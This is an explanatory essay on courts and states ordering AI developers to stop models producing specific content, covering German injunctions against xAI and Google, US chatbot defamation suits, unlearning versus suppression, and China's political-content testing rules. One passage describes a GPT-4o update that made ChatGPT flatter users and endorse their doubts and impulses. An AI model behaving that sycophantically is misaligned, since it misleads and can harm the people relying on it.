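# When states order AI developers to make models stop producing specific content

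## What a state can demand of an AI developer, and where in the system the change is made

On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim, generated by its chatbot Grok, that the German campaigning association Campact gets a large share of its money from the federal budget (LG Hamburg, 2025). Each breach can cost xAI up to €250,000.

An output order is a binding demand by a court, regulator or other public authority that a developer's AI system stop producing specified content. Authorities in several countries now issue such orders, and opinion about them falls into three broad camps. Some people hold that a developer must answer for its system's false statements, some that a state may limit what AI says about politics, and others that the orders are censorship. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how a chatbot produces an answer,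 because an order can take effect only in the parts of the system that the developer can change.

### From training data to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, divides the development of these systems into stages. The developer first collects and cleans a huge amount of text and images, largely from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, a neural network, a program made of many connected processing units, is trained on billions or trillions of examples. Whenever its output is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strength of the connections. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that determine how the trained model responds. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds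 of millions of dollars.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on chosen examples to change its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers on correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

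Users interact with a model through a system built around it. This system usually includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), often web search, and often a filter, which is a keyword list or a second model that checks prompts or answers and blocks some of them. Suppose a user asks whether an association depends on public money. The system places the system prompt before the question, may run a search and attach the pages it finds, and feeds all of this to the model. The model then computes a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of words. The filter may block the question before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the user.

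A false statement can enter at almost any of these steps, and sometimes no source contains it. In LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court considered the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The court found that one summary had tied a publishing house to other, dubious companies, although none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

### Where the developer can act

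A developer can intervene at every step on this path. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compared three interventions: filtering the training data, fine-tuning, and controls that operate while the system is running. In their comparison, deeper changes require more computing resources. Changing the training data alters the model fundamentally but requires very large computing resources, while run-time controls require few and make only surface-level changes.

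| Point of action | What the developer does | Cost | Speed | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Deletes or adds material and trains a new model | Very high | Weeks or months, then fine-tuning and tests | Fundamental: the new model has different weights |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the existing weights with chosen examples | Moderate to high | Slower than an edit to the instructions, since the result needs testing | Persistent, though later training can undo it |
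| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions | Negligible | Hours | Superficial and imprecise: the weights stay as they were |
| Web search | Excludes some pages or prefers others | Low | Hours or days | Reaches only answers that draw on a search |
| Filter | Blocks certain prompts or finished answers | Low to moderate | Quick for a keyword list, slower for a second model that needs training | Superficial: the model can still produce the text |

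OpenAI made two of these repairs in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Late on a Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, which it said mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The second figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. OpenAI had an older version ready to put back, but a court usually wants behaviour that no earlier version shows, so the developer has to fine-tune the model again. According to OpenAI, each component of the faulty update had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, and the combined update still passed the company's checks. A change to the weights made to satisfy a judge could go wrong in the same way.

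The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot fully use any of these options because it can no longer change every copy. Filters and system prompts are also not included with the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever builds a product on such a model has to add these controls again.

### What authorities ask for

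The narrowest demand is that a model stop making a specific statement. The Hamburg judges quoted Grok's whole post, a list of five organisations that supposedly depend on state funding, and underlined the words they prohibited. A developer can try to meet such a demand with a filter or a line in the system prompt.

A demand to correct X requires more, because the system has to give the accurate answer rather than say nothing. Virginia's data protection law includes a right to correction, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that for a trained model this could mean replacing the wrong data with the right data and retraining. Supplying the accurate fact through the system prompt or a search result would take far less work. Google's summaries about the publisher eventually resembled a correction, with an explicit warning not to confuse the business with a dubious one mentioned in similar contexts.

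Other demands concern what the model has stored about X, regardless of what it outputs. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Lawyers still dispute whether and how that right applies to a trained model. California gives businesses 45 days to act on a deletion request, extendable to 90, and a large pre-training run could take most of that time. Some regulators may go further and seek the destruction of an entire model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement.

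The broadest demand is to change how the model treats a whole subject. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require output to accord with "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the Chinese regulator expects each provider to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A list of forbidden sentences could not meet such a broad requirement, so Chinese companies start with the training data and continue through the later stages.

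### Who is asking

Which authority makes a demand largely determines how precise it is and whether the developer can contest it. In a private suit, the claimant has to challenge specific statements, and the judges rule on each. The Munich court granted most of what the publisher and its parent company wanted but refused to ban two statements. One was a claim of cooperation with a debt collector, which the claimants had not shown to be false. The other appeared in neither of the summaries before the court.

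A regulator can look at a product as a whole and over a longer period. One example is the European Commission's investigation of the platform X over systemic risks posed by Grok (noted in the law firm newsletter ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026*, 2026), though an investigation is not yet an order. Election authorities work to a deadline set by the vote and tend to write rules for every provider at once, as with Brazil's 2026 ban on chatbots recommending candidates. A government can also legislate by decree for its whole market. The Chinese rules come close to that, since a state agency issued them and they bind all providers of services to the public.

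Informal pressure is a demand that officials make by letter, threat or public statement, without a binding order; Americans often call it jawboning. Ball and Hackemann give the example of the Trump administration pressing technology companies to remove instructions on diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. Because there is no order, the company has nothing to appeal and outsiders have no text to compare the result with. Changes an owner makes voluntarily, such as those Elon Musk announced to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, fall outside both categories, even if the engineering is much the same.

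### Suppression and removal

A developer can suppress unwanted content or remove it. Suppression keeps the content out of a system's answers, though the model may still be able to produce it. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data, or of a particular piece of knowledge, from the model's weights. Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that policymakers and researchers regularly confuse the two. The term "unlearning" adds to the confusion. It refers to methods meant to make a trained model lose specified data, facts or abilities without full retraining, but most of the methods called unlearning in generative AI only suppress content.

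Training on a sentence slightly changes many of a model's weights, and training on countless other sentences changes the same weights. A developer therefore cannot delete the sentence from the model and leave everything else untouched, the way an operator can delete a record from a database. The only sure way to remove its influence is to delete it from the dataset and train a new model. Some methods give the same guarantee with less retraining, but they work only if the developer built them into the model's original training.

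Even cleaning the dataset is hard, because it can be unclear what to delete. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a person's request that a company delete all pictures of her covers family photographs with other people in them, or pictures where she is in the background. The boundary is even less clear for a concept. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman and still leave in pictures of people wearing Spiderman Halloween costumes. But deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would ruin the model for many other uses.

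Removing content from the training data does not guarantee that a model will stop producing it. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse among them. It still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because the training data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Ball and Hackemann are more confident about removal, arguing that information absent from pre-training cannot appear unless later training or the conversation supplies it. The CommonCanvas example does not contradict them, because Mickey Mouse was never wholly absent from the data. But a developer working with internet-scale data will rarely be able to show that anything is wholly absent.

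Information that the developer removed from a model can also return during a conversation. A user may type it into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as before. Web search makes this common. If the search results include a page with the false claim about Campact, a model may repeat the claim even if its weights contain no trace of it.

Suppression has the opposite weakness, because the content may remain in the model. It also requires the system to keep some information about what it hides, since a filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman. An order to erase every trace of a subject from a system and also guarantee that the subject never appears in its answers would therefore contain conflicting demands.

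Whether a developer must only block the content or also change the model or its training data depends on the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2019 that Google could honour the right to be forgotten by keeping links out of the search results shown in member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The Hamburg order likewise prohibits a statement without requiring changes to the weights. A filter would probably not satisfy a statute that requires the deletion of training data. Bogen and colleagues advise judges to expect reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results, and warn against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". Their warning applies more strongly to broad concepts than to something as narrow as a single false sentence about one association.

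### How this differs from taking down a post

A post has an author, an address and a fixed wording. A platform can comply with an order to remove it by deleting it, at least until someone uploads a copy. An order against a model concerns text that does not exist until a user asks for it, and the wording varies each time.

In the Munich case, LG München I, the claimants found one summary on 20 January 2026 and a differently worded one on 26 January. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, and a search on 10 February returned a third version that was similar in its essential points. The accusations later disappeared, and Google argued that there was no longer a danger of repetition. It also argued that the requested ban was too vague because it named no search terms. The court rejected both arguments. It defined the ban by the statements as they appeared in the two January summaries, and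 held that the algorithms might display them again, especially since Google had given no undertaking backed by a penalty. It also denied Google the protection of notice-and-takedown rules, under which a search engine need act only after a complaint, because the summaries were Google's own content.

The developer must decide for itself what counts as the same statement. A filter for the exact words of Grok's post will miss paraphrases. A filter that blocks any answer containing both "Campact" and "federal funds" will also block the true statement that Campact receives no federal funds. This is overblocking, which means refusing or deleting lawful content along with the content an order targets.

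The Hamburg case falls between the two situations. Grok had published its answer as a reply on X, and the post was still online when the judges ruled, which they gave as a reason for acting quickly. xAI could delete the post as any platform would, but controlling how Grok answered the next person who asked was a separate problem.

### Where the views divide

The three camps disagree mainly about whether such orders can be carried out, checked and contained. Whether they can be carried out is a technical question. A duty to prevent false statements makes sense only if filters, further training or unlearning can prevent them without suppressing too many lawful answers.

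Checking compliance is difficult because outsiders usually see only the model's answers. After the injunction in *LG Hamburg*, the German news site heise online asked Grok about Campact's funding, and the chatbot correctly replied that taxes do not fund it. Nobody outside xAI could tell from that reply whether the company had changed the weights, the instructions or the search results, or whether a differently worded question would bring back the old claim.

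Containment concerns how the tools are used afterwards. As Ball and Hackemann argue, the techniques that stop a model from giving out bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold a historical fact or a political opinion. People who would readily accept the Hamburg order may still disagree about whether courts and governments, once they can order such changes, will limit their orders to false statements.

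## The view that developers must answer for false statements their models make

Defamation law makes newspapers and private individuals answer for false statements that damage someone's reputation, and supporters of this view want courts to treat AI developers the same way. They first contrast chatbots with search engines. If a search engine lists a page that calls someone a fraudster, the page's author made the accusation and the search company only helped people find it. If a chatbot makes an accusation that appears on no page, the company's own system composed it.

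The company is also the only party that can stop the system from repeating the false statement. The person accused can only complain to the company, and usually has nobody else to sue, because the user who typed the question did not write the answer and the accusation may not appear in any of the source pages.

Developers reply that no employee wrote or read the false statement, and that users know chatbots make mistakes. Two German courts have rejected such arguments, though so far only in interim proceedings.

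### Campact v. xAI

The dispute behind the Hamburg order began on 6 August 2025, when the @grok account replied to a German user on X. Its entry on Campact read, in translation, "High share from federal funds; politically active". Campact denied receiving any money from state institutions, directly or indirectly, and heise online reports that private donations fund its work. The association applied for an interim injunction, a provisional order that a court can issue before hearing the full case, and obtained one without an oral hearing.

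xAI is an American company, so the judges first had to establish that a Hamburg court could rule on the matter. They relied on the reply itself, which was in German, stood under a German post, addressed German readers and concerned a German association. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* that the court did not rely on the general availability of X and Grok in Germany. On that reasoning, an English answer about an American would probably not give a German court jurisdiction.

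Under German law, someone who makes a factual claim that harms a reputation has to show that it is true. xAI had the chance to do so but submitted nothing, so the judges treated the claim as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings. Campact seems to be right on the facts, but the same procedure could lead a court to ban a true statement. The court valued the dispute at €10,000, and xAI had nothing to gain from keeping one sentence about a German association. A developer in that position may stay silent even when the sentence is true. A newspaper, by contrast, has a reporter with notes and a reason to defend the story.

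The judges in LG Hamburg also found that users of X do not discount Grok's posts for being machine-generated. Grok's output described its statements as fact-based, which the judges thought would lead users to trust them more. They held xAI responsible for the statements because it operates the account and had adopted them as its own by presenting them there. This argument fits a public account better than a private chat, where only the person who asked sees the answer.

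The injunction bars xAI from repeating the underlined words or having others spread them. When heise online later asked Grok about the injunction, the chatbot replied that the injunction existed and that Grok adjusted its responses to respect the law. The model generated that explanation the same way it had generated the false claim, so the explanation is not evidence of what xAI's engineers changed.

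xAI could still contest the injunction, and at the time of heise online's article the main proceedings were pending. The published copy of the order lists its finality as unknown. A Hamburg ruling on Grok that reports dated to March 2026 is probably the same order. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, describes the same false claim about a German association and mentions no second judgment.

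### The Munich judgment against Google

The Munich court gave much fuller reasons on 28 May 2026. When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary for that search began with "Yes", followed by a statement that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Between them, the two summaries before the court contained claims that the business lured customers into subscription traps, billed them after phone calls that never took place and demanded payment from people who had already paid. They also included advice for readers on how to respond.

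Google's main defence was the rule that search engines need not act until they receive a complaint. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had applied it in 2018, requiring them to act only against obvious violations of the law. The court reasoned that a search engine's operator has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists and cannot check every page, and that people could not make sense of the mass of information online without search engines.

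The Munich judges held in LG München I that neither reason covers an AI summary, because Google can compare the summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, and people can still find their way around the internet with only the ordinary list of links. An earlier ruling on autocomplete did not help Google, because autocomplete suggests a question, whereas the summary gave an answer. The first source listed for that answer was a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publishers.

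Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied with a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a false headline that readers can understand on its own, even if the article corrects it. The summaries could also be understood on their own, and nothing in them indicated that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google had labelled the text as an AI overview, which identifies how it was produced but does not warn readers that a particular accusation may be wrong. A clear warning inside the summary might have helped Google more.

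The court took the lack of any other remedy seriously. The publishers could not sue the writers of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could also ignore any falsehood that took some research to expose. Data protection law lets individuals complain about false personal data, but it does not protect companies.

Google's right to free expression did not outweigh these considerations. The judges accepted that a foreign company can invoke the right in principle, and they classed some of the contested statements as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. But these opinions expressed nobody's conviction because an algorithm had produced them, and the court saw the service mainly as a commercial activity. The opinions also rested on facts that Google could not show to be true. Google submitted customer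 reviews complaining about late deliveries and poor service, but the court held that anonymous reviews prove little and that none of these described the subscription traps mentioned in the summary.

The judges left open whether a company must check its summaries before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. Google answered their lawyers' email by referring them to an online form, and three weeks later it asked for more information. According to the court, Google never compared the summary with its sources. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the finding that the summaries are Google's own content. The court also refused to limit the ban to Germany, since other EU countries recognise such judgments.

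Google told Reuters in June that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). A spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not about how the summaries work in general. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no decision on an appeal.

### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin disagreed about how users understand Google's summaries. According to Grünecker, it held that users see them as digests of other people's websites, and that Google merely provides the technical framework. The claimants relied on trademark and unfair competition law, so the judges had to decide whether the text was Google's own commercial communication. The two rulings are therefore compatible, but their assumptions about the average user are hard to reconcile.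 If the Berlin judges are right about how people read the summaries, the Munich court's comparison with newspaper headlines is weaker.

According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a Frankfurt court dismissed a complaint by plastic surgeons in September 2025 because the summary they objected to was not false when read in full. The court also confirmed that Google could be liable for a false summary.

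On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had credited the clinic's two directors with specialist titles they did not hold. The court rejected the clinic's argument that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the result with a 2024 Canadian decision about another company's chatbot. The judges allowed a further appeal, according to the text of the ruling published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, and the ruling was not yet final when the lawyer Eckert (2026) described it in *Liability for AI*.

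The Hamm case complicates the argument from control. The court held the clinic liable as the business that had offered the chatbot to customers. Such a business can rewrite the chatbot's instructions or switch it off, but it often cannot change the model. The Hamburg and Munich cases did not raise this difficulty, because xAI and Google operate the systems they develop. Offlimits (2026), a Dutch ruling against xAI, also involved a developer that runs its own chatbot, but it concerned undressing images made with Grok.

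### Volokh's duty to block after notice

In U.S. federal law, Section 230 protects internet companies from liability for information that someone else provides. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that it does not cover what an AI system composes. In his Reason article on the Munich case, *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, he points out that the provision withholds protection from anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A company whose program turns harmless source text into an accusation has helped to create it. Like the Munich judges, Volokh also argues that immunity for AI output would leave victims with no one to sue, whereas someone libeled in a website post can at least in theory sue the person who wrote it.

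Without Section 230, the developer's best defence is ignorance. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. No one at an AI company knows what a chatbot will tell a particular user, so the public figure can hardly prove actual malice for the first false answer.

Volokh's article *Large Libel Models?* considers what happens when someone tells a company that its software regularly produces a specific false statement about them. The company then knows about the statement, so if it does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it, Volokh argues, a court could find that the company acted with knowing or reckless disregard for the truth. Volokh also argues that private individuals who prove actual damage could sue over a negligently designed product, even if the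 company did not know about the particular statement.

A duty that begins with a complaint answers one of the developers' stronger objections, that they cannot prevent every error in advance. An analysis mentioned in *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* found inaccuracies in roughly 10 per cent of Google's AI summaries. A company that had to pay for each inaccuracy from the moment it appeared might well withdraw the product. A complaint gives the company's engineers a specific person and claim to work on.

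The obvious danger is that a politician or business with something to hide will complain about a true statement, and the company will block it because that costs less than investigating. The firm Grünecker raises a similar worry that the Munich approach could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Volokh's version offers some protection, because a company that investigates a complaint and has good reason to think the statement is true does not act recklessly by leaving it up. Under the burden of proof that the Hamburg court applied, the same company would lose unless it could show that the statement was true. The American standard therefore seems better suited to complaints about matters of public interest, though it protects victims less.

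The Munich claimant got a temporary injunction, while most American claimants ask for damages, which may push a company to block a statement but do not order it to. Volokh expects such an injunction to be harder to get in the United States, where the rule against prior restraint makes courts reluctant to ban speech before a trial.

### The American lawsuits

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT linked him to accusations of fraud and embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI because Walters had not proved actual malice, according to techyes' *Anti diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now*. The article also cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that no American court had yet awarded damages in a defamation case about a chatbot.

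Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land, Google's AI had invented a lawsuit by the state's attorney general against the company. If the company counts as a private figure, it may not have to prove actual malice, which would make its case a better test of Volokh's negligence argument than Walters's was. There appears to be no reported ruling on the merits.

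Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two developers. He first sued Meta, over its chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The parties settled on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on whether Meta was liable.

In October 2025 Robby Starbuck sued Google for at least $15 million over false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. He alleges in his complaint that Google's systems cited nonexistent news articles to support the claims, which reached about 2.8 million users. He also says in it that he sent Google cease-and-desist letters for about two years, according to Particle.news' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*. Google's spokesperson replied that most of the claims concerned errors by Bard, an older chatbot, "that we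 addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. In court the company argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled, according to Brittain (2025) in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary defamation precedents. The ruling only lets Starbuck try to prove his allegations, and Delaware sets an unusually low bar at this stage, according to a discussion with Volokh in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI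 Libel You?* (2026). The letters to Google will probably matter most if the case goes further. If Starbuck can show that Google received the letters and that the same accusations kept appearing, the court will have to decide whether Google's repairs were prompt and reasonable.

Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model is much weaker, because his evidence is that the chatbot told him so. Before the parties had exchanged evidence, the judge would not rule out that an AI system can review its own programming. But a chatbot that produces false accusations of crimes can also produce false statements about how it was built, and Google's internal records would be far better evidence.

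### How much an order should cover

A more recent case against Google shows how hard it is to describe the falsehood a company must stop. James Keene, an author whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 Google falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence for multiple convictions. He says another answer specified the murders of three women, and a question about his wealth was answered with the claim that his name referred to a criminal. He also alleges that in June 2026, long after he complained, a summary placed him in a prison in North Carolina. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the suit proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, blocking any one of these statements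 would not have stopped the others.

The Hamburg order, with its underlined words, comes closest to a ban on exact wording, but German courts usually extend injunctions to later statements with the same core content. heise online likewise described xAI's duty as making sure that its AI no longer makes the false claim about taxpayers' money. Campact needs this broader reading for the order to be of any use, because a literal one might still let Grok tell users that taxpayers pay for much of Campact's work.

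The Munich court listed the forbidden claims by their meaning, for example that the publisher does not unlock digital content that customers have paid for, so Google cannot comply by swapping one word for another. But the court refused to extend the ban to conclusions that readers might draw for themselves, such as that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in disreputable ways. It held that it could prohibit an implied message only if the message was a factual claim that readers could not avoid drawing from the text.

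Banning a statement by its meaning is the most workable option, but it requires the developer to judge many answers that no court has seen. For example, nobody in the Hamburg case examined the separate claim that "Campact works with groups that receive federal money." And if Campact accepted a federal grant next year, the forbidden statement could become true while the filter kept blocking it. An editor could quickly judge both examples, but a developer needs an automatic system that gets them right every time someone asks.

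An order against every false claim about Keene would protect him better, because he would not have to return to court whenever the wording changed. But Google would have to know the truth about every part of his life, including facts that were never public. The only safe way to obey would be to stop answering questions about him, much as OpenAI has at times blocked certain people's names in ChatGPT. The result would be worse if the order protected an association that campaigns on political issues, because voters would lose true criticism of it along with the false claim about its funding.

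Limiting the ban to claims that a court has examined avoids this, but borderline wordings still have to be judged later. If a new summary resembles an old one, the publishers can ask the Munich court to impose a fine, and the judges will compare the two texts. Google has to decide whether to block the summary before then, and it risks the same maximum fine as xAI or, in the extreme case, detention of its managers. A cautious company will probably block more than the judges prohibited.

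## The view that states may set limits on what AI says about politics

The German courts protected an association and a publisher from false statements about them. Supporters of political limits think a state may also protect its elections, its institutions and peace between its communities, even when a chatbot's answer defames no one.

Supporters of state limits begin with who controls the answers to political questions. Ball and Hackemann observe that growing numbers of people use AI to look up information and that a few powerful companies increasingly dominate the industry. Most countries have no leading developer of their own. Someone in Ankara or Hanoi who asks a chatbot about the government may get an answer shaped by engineers in California, over whom local voters have no influence. Even if states leave the companies alone, developers still select the training examples and write the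 system prompt, so the answers are not neutral. Ball and Hackemann oppose state censorship, but they too count it as misuse when a few powerful actors steer a model for private ends.

Supporters of such limits also point out that states have long regulated political speech in other media. Britain bans paid political advertising on television, and France forbids campaigning on the eve of a vote. Supporters ask why a system used by millions of people should have more freedom than a television station. One answer is that a broadcaster decides what its audience sees, whereas a chatbot usually replies to a question, so banning the reply also limits what citizens can find out.

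Supporters' last argument is about public order. If a chatbot falsely reported a massacre during an ethnic riot, the police would have to deal with the consequences, and a defamation suit would come far too late. Supporters conclude that the state, which has to keep the peace, should be able to act before the harm occurs.

### Protecting the vote and protecting the ruling party

Democracies and authoritarian states both use these arguments, but to justify very different rules. In democracies, the limits protect the vote. An election authority publishes a rule that binds everyone during the campaign, and a court independent of the government can strike it down. Brazil's 2026 ban on chatbots recommending candidates is an example.

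Authoritarian limits protect whoever governs. They forbid criticism of the ruling party, and the officials who impose them answer to that party. Both kinds of law may cite national unity or public order, so the stated purpose is a poor way to tell them apart. Better tests are whether the opposition gets the same protection as the government and whether a judge could realistically rule against the state.

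### China's Interim Measures

China probably has the most detailed authoritarian system. Its legal basis is a set of 24 articles that seven state bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces them in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The articles apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use.

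Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, discrimination, false information and damage to a person's reputation. The same provision therefore requires Chinese providers to prevent both defamation and criticism of the political system, using the same tools.

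Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, much as the Munich court later treated Google's summaries as Google's own. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem, for example by further training, and report it to the authorities. These duties go beyond those in the Hamburg order, which let xAI choose its method.

Any service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 48 new services completed filing in January and February 2026, and another 46 applications or functions completed registration.

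Penalties come mainly from China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious, and some violations lead to criminal prosecution. The internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. Users may report a service that violates the Measures, but no article provides for a court to decide whether a particular answer was lawful.

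### How a Chinese provider tests its model

An engineer can't easily tell from Article 4 whether a model upholds socialist values. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee supplied a test in a technical document, TC260-003, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025 and kept the main numbers. CSET's translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the organisations that drafted it.

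Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight count as violations of socialist core values. One of them is incitement to subvert state power, and another covers harm to national security, national interests and the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial wrongs, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

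Before collecting training data from a source, the provider samples it and rejects it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The provider then filters the data it has collected. For the later checks, it builds several banks of test questions and a keyword list with at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks to socialist values and at least 100 for each form of discrimination.

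| Part of the assessment | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 terms, updated weekly | No pass rate |
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 samples | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to questions about all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
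| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90 per cent requirement applies to the model's output before any further processing. A company whose model readily criticises the party therefore has to change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, because a strict filter alone would not be enough to pass. It can then use a filter to catch what remains. In a test of 1,000 questions, up to 100 answers may still contain forbidden content.

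The refusal tests penalize a model for refusing too much as well as too little. It may answer no more than 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. The bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender, age and health, with at least 20 questions on each, so a model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail.

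The German injunctions have no numerical cap on overblocking, and a court elsewhere could usefully adopt one. In China, though, the cap means that the model has to talk about the political system, while an answer that harms the national image counts as a failure. The safest way to pass is to train the model to give the official account. Users can see the result. A study reported by Desmarais (2026), in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, found that Chinese chatbots often refuse political questions or repeat state narratives.

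### How binding the numbers are

In the 2024 document, the sizes of the keyword list and the main question bank were recommendations ("should"), while the pass rates were requirements ("shall"). The 2025 standard states the 90 per cent rate in its main text but moves the list sizes and both refusal rates to an appendix marked "for reference".

*Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, an analysis by the think tank CEIAS, nevertheless describes the standards as "not merely advisory", because a provider must meet them to get approval for public release. CSET is more doubtful about enforcement, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. However, its doubt concerns the more stringent measures in general and comes just after it mentions new detail on copyright and personal data. For political content, CEIAS is probably closer to the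 truth, because officials do not rely only on a company's own test.

Providers write their own test questions and could choose easy ones, but a press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* also describes a mandatory review in which officials put batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI. Many of these questions concerned politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. Providers are also reportedly expected to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the written minimum of 2,000. Companies may therefore be preparing for a much harder examination than the published one.

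### What China changed in 2025 and 2026

Under the 2024 document, providers were to take measures such as suspending users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in one day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the threshold but requires them to announce the rule to users. It also drops an instruction to guide the model towards "positive" content.

Its new rules for models that run on a user's own device are meant to keep some control over copies that the developer has given away. The device must carry a keyword list for checking the model's answers, update the list whenever it connects to the network, and keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. These requirements work for a phone maker's official assistant, but they do little about a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it without the accompanying software.

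In April 2026 five Chinese agencies issued separate measures for services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The December 2025 draft also banned content that endangers national security, damages national honour or spreads rumours that disrupt economic and social order, according to Chinascope's *China Proposes Legislation to Regulate AI-Generated Content and Protect National Security*.

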